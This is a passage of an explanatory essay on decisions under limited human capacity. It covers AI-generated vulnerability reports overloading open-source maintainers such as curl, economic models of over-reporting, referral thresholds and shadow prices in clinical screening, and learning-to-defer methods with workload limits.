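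Microsoft's figures show this happening at a company that pays its staff to do the work. *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) cites a conference talk about the company's queue. Submissions had risen tenfold to about 10,000 a month, while the share with nothing to fix had fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%. An engineer needs at least an hour to confirm that a reported problem doesn't exist, so a perfect filter would save 2,400 hours a month, the work of about 15 people. It would still leave 7,600 reports a month, more than seven times the number Microsoft used to receive.

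In the invented screening example, the looser threshold led to fewer cases found because healthy people took appointments from the sick. If nearly every report of a software flaw is true, almost every hour goes to a real problem, so the number fixed need not fall. But minor flaws can still take time from serious ones, and security reports can take time from other work.

Stenberg says AI tends to find problems that no user has ever run into, often by combining options in ways that nobody would in practice. Like overdiagnosed cancers, these flaws are correctly identified, but treating them may help nobody. The curl project can't ignore the minor ones, because the CVE programme has an appeals process and someone else would then register them.

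The clearest evidence that vulnerability reports crowd out other work comes from July 2026, when curl stopped accepting them for the month. Its maintainers went back to reviewing new features, improving documentation and working on neglected code. Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Paying customers noticed no difference, and he knew of no attack resulting from the pause, though he accepted that it was too early to be sure.

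There is less evidence that minor reports delay serious fixes. On September 15 a researcher at Anthropic used the company's scanner to find and report one of curl's worst flaws in years. Despite the many other reports, the team confirmed it within hours, cut two weeks from its release schedule and shipped the fix after 29 days, along with fixes for 21 less serious vulnerabilities. If the same report had arrived on July 1, it might have waited a month.

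### Whether it is better to know

An unfixed flaw becomes more dangerous as more people learn of it. Under the 90-day disclosure convention, if maintainers have a queue longer than 90 days, details of a flaw may be published before they have a fix. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents need fewer public clues to work out a flaw, so keeping it secret protects users for less time.

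The opposing view is that the flaws already existed and attackers can run the same models. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that a report used to give maintainers rare knowledge and time to act on it, but that neither is worth much when anyone can ask a model. He adds that attackers probably have the same trouble telling real flaws from false ones. Stenberg likewise expects that if curl had not asked for Anthropic's 45 findings, someone else would have found and reported them. The many duplicates in Anthropic's ledger lend this some support by suggesting that different searches find the same flaws.

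Defenders have gained most where the organisation that looks for flaws also employs the people who fix them. While testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two Firefox versions before. Companies using another Anthropic tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. At about that time, volunteers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The flaws may have differed in severity, but Anthropic attributes the difference in speed largely to who fixes them.

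No one has measured the harm from the open-source backlog. Garrity found that attackers were using almost none of the catalogued Glasswing flaws, but an attack on an unpublished flaw could easily go unnoticed. On balance, it seems better to tell maintainers about serious flaws, because attackers could still find them if maintainers weren't told. The case for sending dozens of trivial flaws to a small volunteer team is much weaker.

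### Why people send too many reports

People who send reports don't pay for the time it takes to review them. If a report has a chance *p* of earning a reward *B*, and costs *c* to prepare, sending it is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > *c*.

This condition does not include the maintainer's time. curl's average reward was about $1,100. If a report took $200 worth of work to prepare, sending it would be worthwhile only if it had at least an 18% chance of success. If AI cut the cost to $5, a one in 220 chance would be enough. If each report took an hour to read, the maintainers could then spend 220 hours reading reports for each reward they paid.

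Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* collects 50 cases in which effort used to act as a filter. One of the best documented concerns cover letters on a freelancing site. As applicants began using AI to tailor their letters to each job, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply fell by 51%.

### Crying wolf

In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts models a similar problem in banking, where the sender is penalized for silence instead of rewarded for reporting. A bank can pay to monitor a transaction and then judges whether it looks suspicious. Its judgement is better than chance but sometimes wrong. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how suspicious the bank was, and decides how hard to investigate. If investigators uncover money laundering that the bank did not report, they fine the bank. If the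 bank reports a legitimate transaction, it only has to do the paperwork.

Suppose a transaction looks innocent to the bank but has a chance *q* of being laundering, and investigators have a chance *I* of finding out. With a fine *F* and a reporting cost *c*, the bank will report it anyway when

*q* × *I* × *F* > *c*.

With very low fines, the bank doesn't monitor and reports nothing. With moderate fines, it monitors and reports only what looks suspicious. Once fines are high enough to satisfy the condition above, it reports everything, so a report no longer helps investigators decide where to look.

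Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 transactions are laundering and the bank's judgement is right 90% of the time. If the bank reports only the transactions it finds suspicious, it files 180 reports, half of them correct. In the model, investigators try harder when laundering is more likely. If their chance of uncovering the truth equals the chance that a transaction is laundering, they prosecute about 45 of the 100 laundering cases when they receive those 180 reports. If the bank reports all 1,000, they prosecute ten, the same as with no reports. Even if they spent as much on investigation as they did with 180 reports, they would prosecute only 21.

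Takáts describes prosecutions rising and then falling as fines increase. He calls this an "information Laffer curve", after the idea that very high tax rates can reduce revenue. He shows that when reporting is too cheap compared with monitoring, no fine works, because any fine high enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report everything. He warns that technology will probably make reporting cheaper, and proposes charging banks a fee for each report.

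American data up to 2004 are consistent with the model. Fines and reports rose steeply, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But many other things changed in those years, including investigators' priorities after the attacks of September 2001. Italian data are less gloomy. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after inspections and found that inspections led to more reports, and that the additional reports were not all poor. More pressure can therefore bring in useful information, at least up to a point.

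### How well the model fits bug bounties

The conditions for reporting have nearly the same form for bounty hunters and banks. A bounty hunter gains from a correct report and a bank avoids a fine by reporting, but neither loses much from a false one. The false reports that curl received in 2025 fit the model well. In a May 2025 statement, later reposted by a forum user called Artwork, Stenberg said he would charge the senders if he could, which is Takáts's remedy. Ideally, the fee would equal the value of the maintainer time a report uses, which is a shadow price of the kind the next section derives.

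The 2026 reports fit the model less well. When curl stopped paying, *B* fell to whatever senders gained in credit and reputation. If money had been the main motive, the number of reports should have fallen, but it roughly doubled. False reports did nearly vanish, as the model predicts, but the AI models people used were also improving. Other large projects saw the same change in quality, so better AI probably explains more of that change than the end of curl's bounty does.

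Bug reports can also carry far more information than a bank's reports. They often include a test that maintainers can run, so a true report stays convincing however many others arrive. Senders now mostly exaggerate severity. In May, security firms checked Glasswing findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% of them as real flaws but agreed with the severity rating for only 62.4% of the findings checked. If senders call too many flaws serious, the label stops helping maintainers choose what to fix first, which is the same loss of information that Takáts described.

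### What projects have tried

Some programmes now limit AI-assisted submissions, restrict people without a track record or accept only one report at a time. Ellis, who helped build the bounty company Bugcrowd, accepts such limits as a temporary measure but opposes them as a long-term answer, because a flaw that people are not allowed to report is still a risk. He would rather improve the review process and give the people who send reports better tools and training. His point is strongest for serious flaws, so limiting only reports of minor ones would avoid much of the problem.

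curl has adopted something close to that. Since October 26 it has asked people to file low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, keeping only the worst private. Over 90% of past submissions quickly turned out to be below high severity. Stenberg expects the work per report to stay the same but hopes that more people will share it. He accepts that attackers will learn of some flaws slightly earlier. It is too soon to know whether outsiders will do enough of the work to justify that.

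He also asks people to send a fix with each report, and says even a fix that is 80% right reduces the load. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scanner now includes fixes with its reports. In the batch that curl received, some proposed fixes were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to study the report and write a new fix.

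A bad fix can be worse than none if a tired maintainer accepts it. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two models from mid-2026 write patches for six serious, complex vulnerabilities. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without changing how the software behaved. They picked difficult flaws and sometimes gave the models incomplete or wrong information, so the success rate on ordinary flaws is probably higher. Someone who knows the code still has to review each patch, and that person is usually the overloaded maintainer.

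The most promising result so far comes from a pilot in which the people sending reports did more of the work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 private reports for six projects. Software did the first scan, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each problem and worked out a solution. Maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 by November 15, and 14 of the fixes were already in official releases, according to the Taiwanese news report *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026). A maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick said that reading and understanding a report used to take 30 to 60 minutes before work on a fix could start, and that these reports were much quicker to deal with.

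The pilot's fix rate was 56%, compared with 12% for Glasswing, even though the pilot sent more reports per project, about 16 on average compared with seven or eight. The comparison favours the pilot because its six projects had already received security funding from GitHub and may have had more time than most. But the human checking took only about two days per project. If that means two days of one person's time, checking reports for all 680 projects in Anthropic's programme would take about six person-years.

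Technology companies could easily pay for that checking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others have already pledged $12.5 million to two open-source security programmes, according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*. Paying for checking would shorten maintainers' queue, but more confirmed flaws would also reach them. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the pilot, said fixing flaws is now the hard part and depends entirely on maintainers' limited time, so some of the money would have to pay for that time too.

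## How to set a threshold when referrals are limited

Like a software project, a clinic has to put a value on its specialists' time, so that it can decide how likely disease should be before someone gets an appointment. That decision depends only on the patient when there are plenty of appointments, but when there are too few, it also depends on who else could use the appointment.

### The rule

Suppose a model gives each person a probability *p* of having a disease. Referring someone who has it brings a benefit *B*, and referring someone who doesn't brings a cost *C*, such as worry or the risk of the procedure. On average a referral gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worthwhile when

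*p* ≥ *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

If *B* is 20 and *C* is 1, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%.

Now suppose the clinic has too few slots for everyone above 4.8%. It does the most good by starting with the highest probability and working down until the slots run out. Say this happens at 9.5%. One more slot would go to someone with almost the same probability and bring an average gain of 0.095 × 20 − 0.905 × 1, or about 1. That gain is the *shadow price* of a slot, κ. A referral should now go ahead only if it gains at least κ, so the rule becomes

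*p* ≥ (*C* + κ) ÷ (*B* + *C*).

When κ is 1, the threshold is 2/21, or 9.5%, twice what it was with spare slots. Someone with a 7% chance of disease would still gain 0.47 on average from an appointment, but the clinic can do more good by giving it to somebody else.

In some services κ is zero. Stanford gives the example of a risk equation that doctors use to decide who should take statins. The drugs are widely available, so doctors can treat everyone above the basic threshold.

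The rule also explains why the tuberculosis researchers in Uganda wanted the lowest-scoring man and the lowest-scoring woman they tested to have the same chance of disease. If a programme refers men with at least a 1% chance of disease but only refers women with at least a 4% chance, moving 100 slots from the lowest-scoring men referred to women just below the 4% threshold would find about three more cases.

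*C* should not include the specialist's time if κ already does, or the time is counted twice. True cases may take more time than false ones. If a true case takes three appointments instead of one, the two extra appointments reduce its benefit by 2κ. With κ at 1, the threshold rises from 9.5% to 10.5% (2/19).

### What a referral costs the people waiting

So far we have assumed that the clinic has a fixed number of slots and fills them all. The first section showed that waits become very long as utilisation nears 100%, so the clinic also has to decide what share of its slots to fill.

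In the same one-specialist queue, let λ be the number of referrals arriving each week and μ the number the specialist can see. The clinic has λ/(μ − λ) people in it on average. If each week that a person waits costs *h*, waiting costs *h*λ/(μ − λ) a week in total. The derivative of this with respect to λ is the cost of one more referral, *h*μ/(μ − λ)². The new patient bears *h*/(μ − λ) of it through their own wait, which leaves other people with

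*h*λ ÷ (μ − λ)².

Suppose the specialist can see ten people a week. Each additional referral adds nine weeks in total to everyone else's waits at 90% utilisation, and 38 weeks at 95%.

To turn this into a threshold, suppose a week's delay harms a sick person by 1 unit, which is a twentieth of the benefit of referral, and doesn't harm a healthy person. If one in ten people in the queue is sick, *h* is 0.1.

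| Utilisation | Waiting added for others | κ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 weeks | 0.9 | 9.0% |
| 95% | 38 weeks | 3.8 | 22.9% |

(The patient's own wait reduces *B* a little, which would raise the thresholds to 9.5% and 25.3%.)

The threshold also affects the queue. If a clinic with a threshold of 9.5% is 95% full, its last referral adds 1 unit of benefit but takes 3.8 from other people by delaying them, so the clinic should raise the threshold. Fewer people will then arrive, and each referral will delay others less. If the clinic is only 90% full at the same threshold, the last referral adds 1 unit and takes 0.9 from others, so the clinic can leave the threshold roughly where it is.

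These are long-run averages, and the cost on a particular day depends on how many people are already there. An extra person delays everyone who arrives before the clinic next runs out of patients, and a long queue takes longer to clear. With *n* people present, the cost to others in this model is

*h*λ(*n* + 1) ÷ [μ(μ − λ)].

At 90% utilisation, this gives a threshold of 5.2% when the clinic is empty, 9.0% when it has nine people, the average, and 18.0% when it has 30. A fixed threshold will therefore be too strict in quiet weeks and too loose when a backlog has built up over a holiday. The calculation overstates how far the threshold should move, because a stricter threshold would reduce how many people arrive. An extra referral also does less harm in large departments, which can run fuller before waits rise, and in clinics that see high-risk patients first, where a low-scoring referral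 mostly delays other low-scoring people.

### The limit on an ROC curve

Sameni shows how to find the threshold that just fills the available slots. If a share π of people have the disease and the programme can refer at most a share *m*, then

π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false positive rate ≤ *m*.

On an ROC plot, the operating points that keep referrals within capacity lie on or below a straight line with gradient −(1 − π)/π, where π is the proportion of patients who have the condition. The clinic should use the threshold at which the model's ROC curve crosses this line.

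When 1% of people have the disease, the line has a gradient of −99, so it is almost vertical. If the programme can refer 5% of people, the false positive rate must stay below 5.1% when the model detects no cases and below 4.0% when it detects every case. For a rare disease, limiting referrals is therefore almost the same as limiting false alarms. Sameni points out that capacity may not grow with the number of people tested. If a programme screens twice as many people without hiring anyone, the share it can refer, *m*, halves and the line moves left, so the old threshold will refer too many people.

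Fraiman and Fraiman (2026), in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, prove that no other way of choosing people catches more true cases within such a limit. The best method ranks people by how much more common their features are among the sick than among the healthy, and refers from the top until the slots run out. This gives the same order as ranking by probability. They also propose a measure of success, which equals sensitivity if all the referrals fit. If they don't fit, the measure is

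sensitivity × capacity ÷ referrals.

By this measure, the new model in the invented screening example falls from 92% to 52% at its looser threshold. The formula assumes that specialists see flagged people in no particular order.

They tested the approach on records of 25,000 Taiwanese credit card customers, resampled so that few defaulted. In one case, 200 of every 10,000 customers would default and the bank could review 600. A standard model with its threshold set to use all 600 reviews would find about 60 of the defaulters. The same kind of model with its usual threshold flagged hardly anyone and would find fewer than one.

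That is a weak comparison, because 600 reviews of customers chosen at random would find 12. A fivefold improvement on chance is still large, and most of it comes from setting the threshold to fit the capacity. But Fraiman and Fraiman's objective doesn't penalise false alarms themselves, so filling every slot is always best under it. If needless referrals do harm, a clinic should leave slots empty once the next person's probability falls below *C*/(*B* + *C*).

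### Why the AUC can favour the wrong model

Of the two sepsis models described in the first section, the one with the higher AUC was worse when a hospital could check only a few patients. An extreme example shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are sick.

Model A detects only one obvious form of the disease. Its 50 highest scores go to 40 sick people and 10 healthy ones, and it ranks everyone else at random. Model B puts all the sick people in the top half of its ranking but can't sort people within either half.

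| Appointments | Cases found with model A (AUC 0.69) | Cases found with model B (AUC 0.78) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 150 | 46 | 30 |
| 500 | 68 | 100 |

Model B has the higher AUC, but a clinic with 50 appointments would find four times as many cases with model A. Model B is the better choice only if the clinic has more than about 270 appointments. Most of model B's AUC advantage comes from ranking people who would never be near the front of the queue.

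Conversely, models that perform equally well for the clinic sometimes have very different AUCs. According to Sameni, a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 75% can have an AUC anywhere from 0.60 to 0.95, depending on how it performs at thresholds the clinic doesn't use. Few real models come near the ends of that range. A buyer who knows how many referrals the clinic can handle can avoid the problem by asking how many true cases each model finds within that number of referrals.

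### Net benefit with limited resources

*Net benefit* is a measure that takes account of the consequences of referral. For *n* people and a probability threshold *p*ₜ, it is

true positives ÷ *n* − (false positives ÷ *n*) × *p*ₜ ÷ (1 − *p*ₜ).

If *p*ₜ is *C*/(*B* + *C*), the last fraction equals *C*/*B*, so each false alarm offsets *C*/*B* of a true case. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example in which a missed cancer does four times as much harm as an unnecessary procedure. The threshold is then 20%, and four unnecessary procedures offset one cancer found. Analysts usually compare a model's net benefit with that of treating everyone and treating no one, since a clinic could do either without a model.

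The standard calculation of net benefit assumes that the clinic can act on every flag. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, propose the *realized net benefit*, which is the net benefit that remains when resources are limited. In one of their examples, a hospital has only three intensive care beds for the patients a model selects.

*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* tests a model that predicts death within 30 days among intensive care patients, and its results show how much the limit can matter. To catch 90% of deaths, the model had to flag 37 of every 100 patients, with a PPV of 26%. When it flagged only ten of every 100, it caught 52% of deaths, with a PPV of 55%. Suppose that reviewing a patient who would otherwise die does ten times as much good as a needless review does harm, and that staff review flagged patients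 in no particular order.

| Per 100 patients | Flag 37 | Flag 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Net benefit if staff can review everyone flagged | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Net benefit if staff can review ten | 1.9 | 5.1 |

Net benefit is measured in true cases per 100 patients. The looser threshold gives about a third more net benefit than the stricter one when reviews are unlimited, but nearly two-thirds less when only ten are available. In a second set of records, flagging ten patients caught only 34% of deaths.

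Some limits are less rigid. Singh and colleagues also consider a hospital that can convert surgical beds into intensive care beds for patients at very high risk. This recovers some of the lost benefit, but a false positive is worse when it takes up a converted bed. When extra capacity can be bought, κ can't exceed the additional cost of that capacity. If *B* is 10, *C* is 1, and staff can work overtime at an additional cost of 2 per review, κ is at most 2 and the threshold never needs to rise above 3/11, or 27%.

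A hospital can do these calculations before it starts using a model. The protocol for *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome* includes plans for a simulation of this kind for a rare connective-tissue disorder, because specialists are scarce and the AUC doesn't measure how many referrals they could handle.

Clinics should not confuse the threshold with the average quality of referrals. *A Prognostic Model for Critically Ill Children* reports that its model was useful at thresholds of 7.5% and above. At 7.5%, a unit would send 22.7% of admissions to its high-dependency area, with about five needless transfers on average for each correct one. But among the children just above the threshold, there would be about 12 needless transfers for each correct one. A unit that wants no more than five, even among these children, needs a threshold of about 17%.

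### A better model or more specialists

The shadow price is also the most a programme should pay for another slot. The programme could instead spend the money on a better model. Suppose a clinic fills all 500 of its slots, and *B* is 20, *C* is 1 and κ is 1. Raising PPV by one percentage point replaces five needless referrals with five true cases. Each replacement gains *B* + *C*, or 21, for a total of 105. The improvement is therefore worth at least 105 more slots, which is over a fifth of the clinic's current capacity.

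*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) compares expanding access with improving prediction. In its set-up, a planner can help only a limited share of the population and chooses the people with the highest predicted benefit. The *prediction-access ratio* is the gain from a small increase in access divided by the gain from a small improvement in prediction. Expanding access is the better investment if this ratio is higher than the cost of the extra access divided by the cost of the better prediction.

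In Perdomo's simplest model, benefits follow a bell curve and the predictor explains a share γ² of their variation. When the share of people the planner can help, α, is only a few per cent, the ratio is roughly γ/α. For example, if the predictor explains 4% of the variation (γ = 0.2) and the planner can help 1% of people (α = 0.01), the ratio is about 20.

Access looks far more valuable here because the comparison is between one more percentage point of access and an increase of 0.01 in γ. Going from 1% to 2% access doubles the number of people helped. If the average benefit in the whole population is close to zero, the total benefit rises by 82% under his formula. Raising γ from 0.20 to 0.21 is only a 5% increase, and it raises the total by 5%. If the planner instead increases each by a tenth, access adds about 9% and prediction 10%. More access has a clearer advantage when most people would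 benefit, because then even people chosen at random gain something.

For yes-or-no outcomes, such as graduating on time, Perdomo finds that expanding access is even more valuable. The planner should usually expand the programme until it can help about as many people as would benefit, and only then improve the predictor.

He assumes that the planner knows the costs, has enough data to use the available information well, and is giving out something that helps most people. He excludes invasive medical examinations because a good predictor also protects people the examination would harm. His results therefore fit tutoring or vaccination better than colonoscopy.

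Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, study programmes that try to find the people in most need. They measure success by the share of those people whom the programme screens, and assume that screening anyone else does no harm. They find that small improvements in prediction help most when a model explains almost none of the variation in need, or almost all of it. In between, capacity usually matters more. If the model explains 15% to 85% of the variation and the programme has no more places than there are people in need, adding one percentage point of capacity lets the programme screen at least as many more of them as explaining one more percentage point of the variation.

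They checked this with records of about 275,000 German jobseekers. Their model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. About 15% of spells were long-term, meaning they lasted more than a year. Screening the tenth of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells would have reached 28% of the long-term unemployed, and screening a quarter would have reached 56%. To reach three-quarters, offices would have had to screen about 40%. A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper did only 1% to 8% worse than the full model, so an office could use the tree and spend the savings on more caseworkers.

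Adding specialists is probably a better investment than improving the model when a clinic already has a reasonable model, needless referrals do little harm, and people just below the threshold are still fairly likely to be ill. A better model is more attractive when the extra appointments would mostly go to healthy people or when specialists take years to train. But even a better model is useful only if the clinic has some capacity to act on its predictions. In *Risk prediction tools in multiple long-term conditions management*, a GP says that giving predictions to practices with no capacity to respond is just another burden.

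Other constraints can matter more than staffing. *Quantifying the Impact of Capacity Constraints in Economic Evaluations* estimated that a shortage of laboratory staff reduced the value of a precision medicine test by about £809,000, while lack of awareness among the bodies that commission care reduced it by £4.9 million.

### Inaccurate probabilities

The rule needs accurate probabilities, which many models don't give. A model is *calibrated* if its predicted risks match actual rates, so that about 10% of the people it gives a 10% risk have the disease. If a model overstates everyone's risk by a factor of two, a threshold of 9.5% refers people whose true risk is as low as about 4.8%. A 4.8% threshold is right for a clinic with spare slots, so the error would cancel the whole adjustment for scarcity.

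If a clinic has 500 slots and refers the people with the highest scores, doubling every score doesn't change who is referred, because the order stays the same. Errors that differ between groups can change who is referred. If a model overstates the risk of older people, they will take slots from younger people who are more likely to be ill. The clinic also needs accurate probabilities to decide when to leave slots empty and to estimate the value of adding another.

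Sameni describes standard ways to adjust a model's scores to match local outcomes without retraining it, but collecting enough confirmed outcomes can take a long time. Published results can also depend on this adjustment. *External validation of the D-PACE score for predicting late high-grade atrioventricular block* reports a net benefit equal to 14 true cases per 100 patients for a heart-rhythm score in Colombia, but that figure is for a version recalibrated on the local patients. A hospital that used the original score might get less benefit.

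A quicker check is to look at people who scored just above the threshold. If a score of 9.5% really means a 9.5% risk, about one in ten of them should have the disease. To learn about people just below the threshold, the clinic would have to refer a few of them at random, which takes slots from others but may be worthwhile when the model is new.

### Unequal benefits

Patients with the same risk can also benefit by different amounts. Suppose κ and *C* are both 1. A young patient with an 8% chance of a fast-growing cancer and a *B* of 40 gains 2.3 on average from a referral. An older patient with a 15% chance of a slow-growing one and a *B* of 5 loses 0.1 on average. A threshold of 9.5% for everyone would refer the older patient and turn away the younger one. The clinic should instead calculate each person's average gain, *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, using that person's own values, and refer those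 who gain at least κ.

*Intervention effects based on potential benefit* (2024) gives rules for choosing whom to treat when only a fixed share of people can have the treatment. *Targeting resources efficiently and justifiably by combining causal machine learning and theory* reports that the same resources bring more benefit when planners estimate their effect on each person or group.

But benefit is harder to estimate than risk, because hospital records show who turned out to be ill but not what would have happened to the same patient without treatment. Perdomo warns that predicting treatment effects requires strong assumptions. A sensible compromise is to use different values of *B* for a few broad groups, such as age bands, where trials give good evidence that the benefit differs. Ranking by benefit can also conflict with helping the worst-off, who may gain less from the same treatment,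 and no estimate can settle which aim should take priority.

### Whether a moving threshold is fair

If the threshold changes with the length of the queue, a clinic might refer a patient with a 7% risk in a quiet month and turn away another with the same risk in a busy one. This is a serious objection, because patients can't control when they fall ill. A fixed threshold also treats similar patients differently, since those referred in a busy month wait longer, but a wait is usually easier to justify than a refusal. Staff also find a stable rule easier to explain.

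Referring a fixed share of people has a similar problem. If a clinic always refers the top 5% of each week's scores, a person's chance of referral depends on who else had a test that week. Basing the threshold on scores from a longer period makes that chance depend less on the week of the test.

Fraiman and Fraiman suggest a compromise for services that receive cases continuously. The service keeps a running average of the share of cases it refers, raises the threshold when the average is above its limit, and lowers it when the average is below. With a long averaging period, a busy week would have little effect on the threshold, but it would still adjust when new equipment changes the scores, as happened in British breast screening. The method tracks the referral rate, not the length of the queue, so it won't clear an existing backlog. A rising threshold may mean that more people are ill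 and the service needs more staff, so managers should also check why it is rising.

Most clinics would probably do best to publish a threshold, change it only a few times a year, and handle short-term peaks by seeing the highest-risk patients first. Anyone well above the threshold should get an appointment however long the queue is. People who narrowly miss it could have a repeat test after a few months, so that those refused in a busy period don't have to wait until the next round of screening.

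## How to build human capacity into a model's objective

The threshold rules change only what a clinic does with the model's scores. A developer could also build the limit on specialists' time into the model's training. That choice is a small case of what AI researchers call the alignment problem, in which developers train a system on something they can measure and hope that it brings about what they want.

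### Accuracy as a stand-in for the goal

The argument that accuracy is the wrong thing to train for has four steps.

1. A screening programme exists to get sick people treated in time.
2. Developers train its model to reduce an average error, to which each case contributes separately.
3. Each referral uses specialist time that another patient could have had.
4. When the specialists are fully booked, a model can therefore make fewer errors while fewer sick people get treated.

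The argument depends mostly on the third step, because accuracy is a reasonable proxy for the goal when the clinic has spare appointments. The conclusion also leaves open what is at fault, since the clinic may only need a different threshold.

Fraiman and Fraiman proved that if every score equals the person's true chance of disease given everything on record, referring people from the highest score down until the slots run out finds the most cases. Knowing the number of slots during training would then add nothing. Ordinary training methods approach such scores when the model is flexible and the data are plentiful, and in that case it is enough to set a new threshold to match the number of slots.

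Real models fall short of this because a simple model fitted to a few thousand patients must make errors somewhere, and ordinary training gives no special weight to errors near the clinic's threshold. The two sepsis models whose ROC curves crossed show that where the errors fall can change which model is better. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites a study of a queue with several classes of job, in which training a rule directly to reduce the cost of waiting did much better than predicting first and optimising afterwards. So it sometimes helps to include capacity in training, though the advantage should shrink as models and data improve.

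A disease score also leaves out how well the specialist would do on the case. If the model and the specialist would both get it right, referring it to the specialist wastes an appointment.

### Deciding who decides

*Learning to defer* means training a model to choose which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a human. In its basic form, the system loses a point for each wrong decision, whether the model or the human made it. The best rule is then to give the human every case that they are more likely than the model to get right.

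That rule puts no limit on how many cases a person gets. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) points out that an analyst who was better than the model and all the other analysts would have to decide every case. Some earlier methods add a fixed penalty for each deferral, but a penalty that suits a full team will send too many cases to a half-staffed team on a holiday.

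The DeCCaF method separates prediction from assignment. A classifier estimates the chance that a case is, for example, fraud. A second model estimates the chance that each analyst would judge the case correctly, using ordinary records in which only one analyst saw each case. Training for both models gives more weight to more serious errors. For each batch, such as one day's alerts, an optimiser then looks for the assignment with the highest total chance of correct decisions. Each case goes to one decision-maker, and nobody gets more than their quota for the day.

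The optimiser gives analysts the cases where they improve most on the model, which are not always the cases they are best at. Suppose an analyst has time for one of two cases, and the model decides the other. On the first case, the analyst would be right 95% of the time and the model 90%. On the second, the figures are 80% and 55%. If the analyst takes the first case, an average of 1.50 of the two decisions will be correct. Giving the analyst the second case instead raises the average to 1.70.

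Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. A first model raised alerts, and each alert went to one of nine simulated analysts or a classifier. The main comparison method, one-vs-all, fits a separate model for each analyst and sends each case to the analyst with the highest score, or to the next highest if that analyst has reached capacity. The table gives the average cost of errors per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1.

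| False positive rate of alerts | Cost of a missed fraud, in false alarms | Classifier alone | Random sharing | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 18 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 18 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

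DeCCaF's costs were 6% to 15% lower than those of one-vs-all, and Alves and colleagues report an average saving of 8.4%. DeCCaF was clearly better in five of the six settings. In the first row, it did no better than assigning cases at random, and the model of the analysts could not predict which of their decisions were likely to be right.

The result is encouraging for sharing out work, but it is weaker evidence about overload. The analysts' mistakes came from a formula, and no run had too few analysts for the work. In every run, each analyst had to take roughly a tenth of the alerts, as did the classifier.

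Researchers also disagree about whether to train the classifier and the deferral rule together. Mozannar and Sontag, who developed an influential version of learning to defer, favoured joint training because the classifier can then specialise in the cases it will keep. Alves and colleagues object that such a classifier will perform worst on the cases it has to take over when staff are away.

Whether joint training is better depends on how often analysts are available. In an invented example, 80 of 100 cases are easy and 20 are hard, and analysts get 90% of the hard ones right. A jointly trained classifier gets 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones right, while a separately trained one gets 93% and 75%. When analysts decide the hard cases, joint training gives 94 correct decisions and separate training gives 92.4. When the classifier decides every case, joint training gives 88 and separate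 training gives 89.4. Joint training is therefore better unless the analysts are away more than about half the time. The objection to it is strongest in places that are usually short of staff, which also most need a capacity limit.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, offer a simpler method that doesn't model the reviewers. The system rejects cases that score below a lower threshold, accepts those above an upper one, and sends the rest to a person. The operator sets a review budget, and the method searches for the pair of thresholds that performs best within it.

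If the goal is to maximize the number of correct decisions and a score *p* is an accurate probability, the system alone errs with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. A reviewer who never errs removes that risk. Review prevents half an error on average at a score of 0.5 but only a hundredth of an error at 0.99, so when reviews are limited, it is best to review the cases nearest 0.5. In a clinic where a missed case does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, review prevents the most harm at a score of about 0.048.

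Muric and Minton's main formula counts only true positives, so a system could maximise it by accepting every case and reviewing none. They also allow for counting all correct decisions instead, and anyone using the framework should do that or weigh false positives against false negatives.

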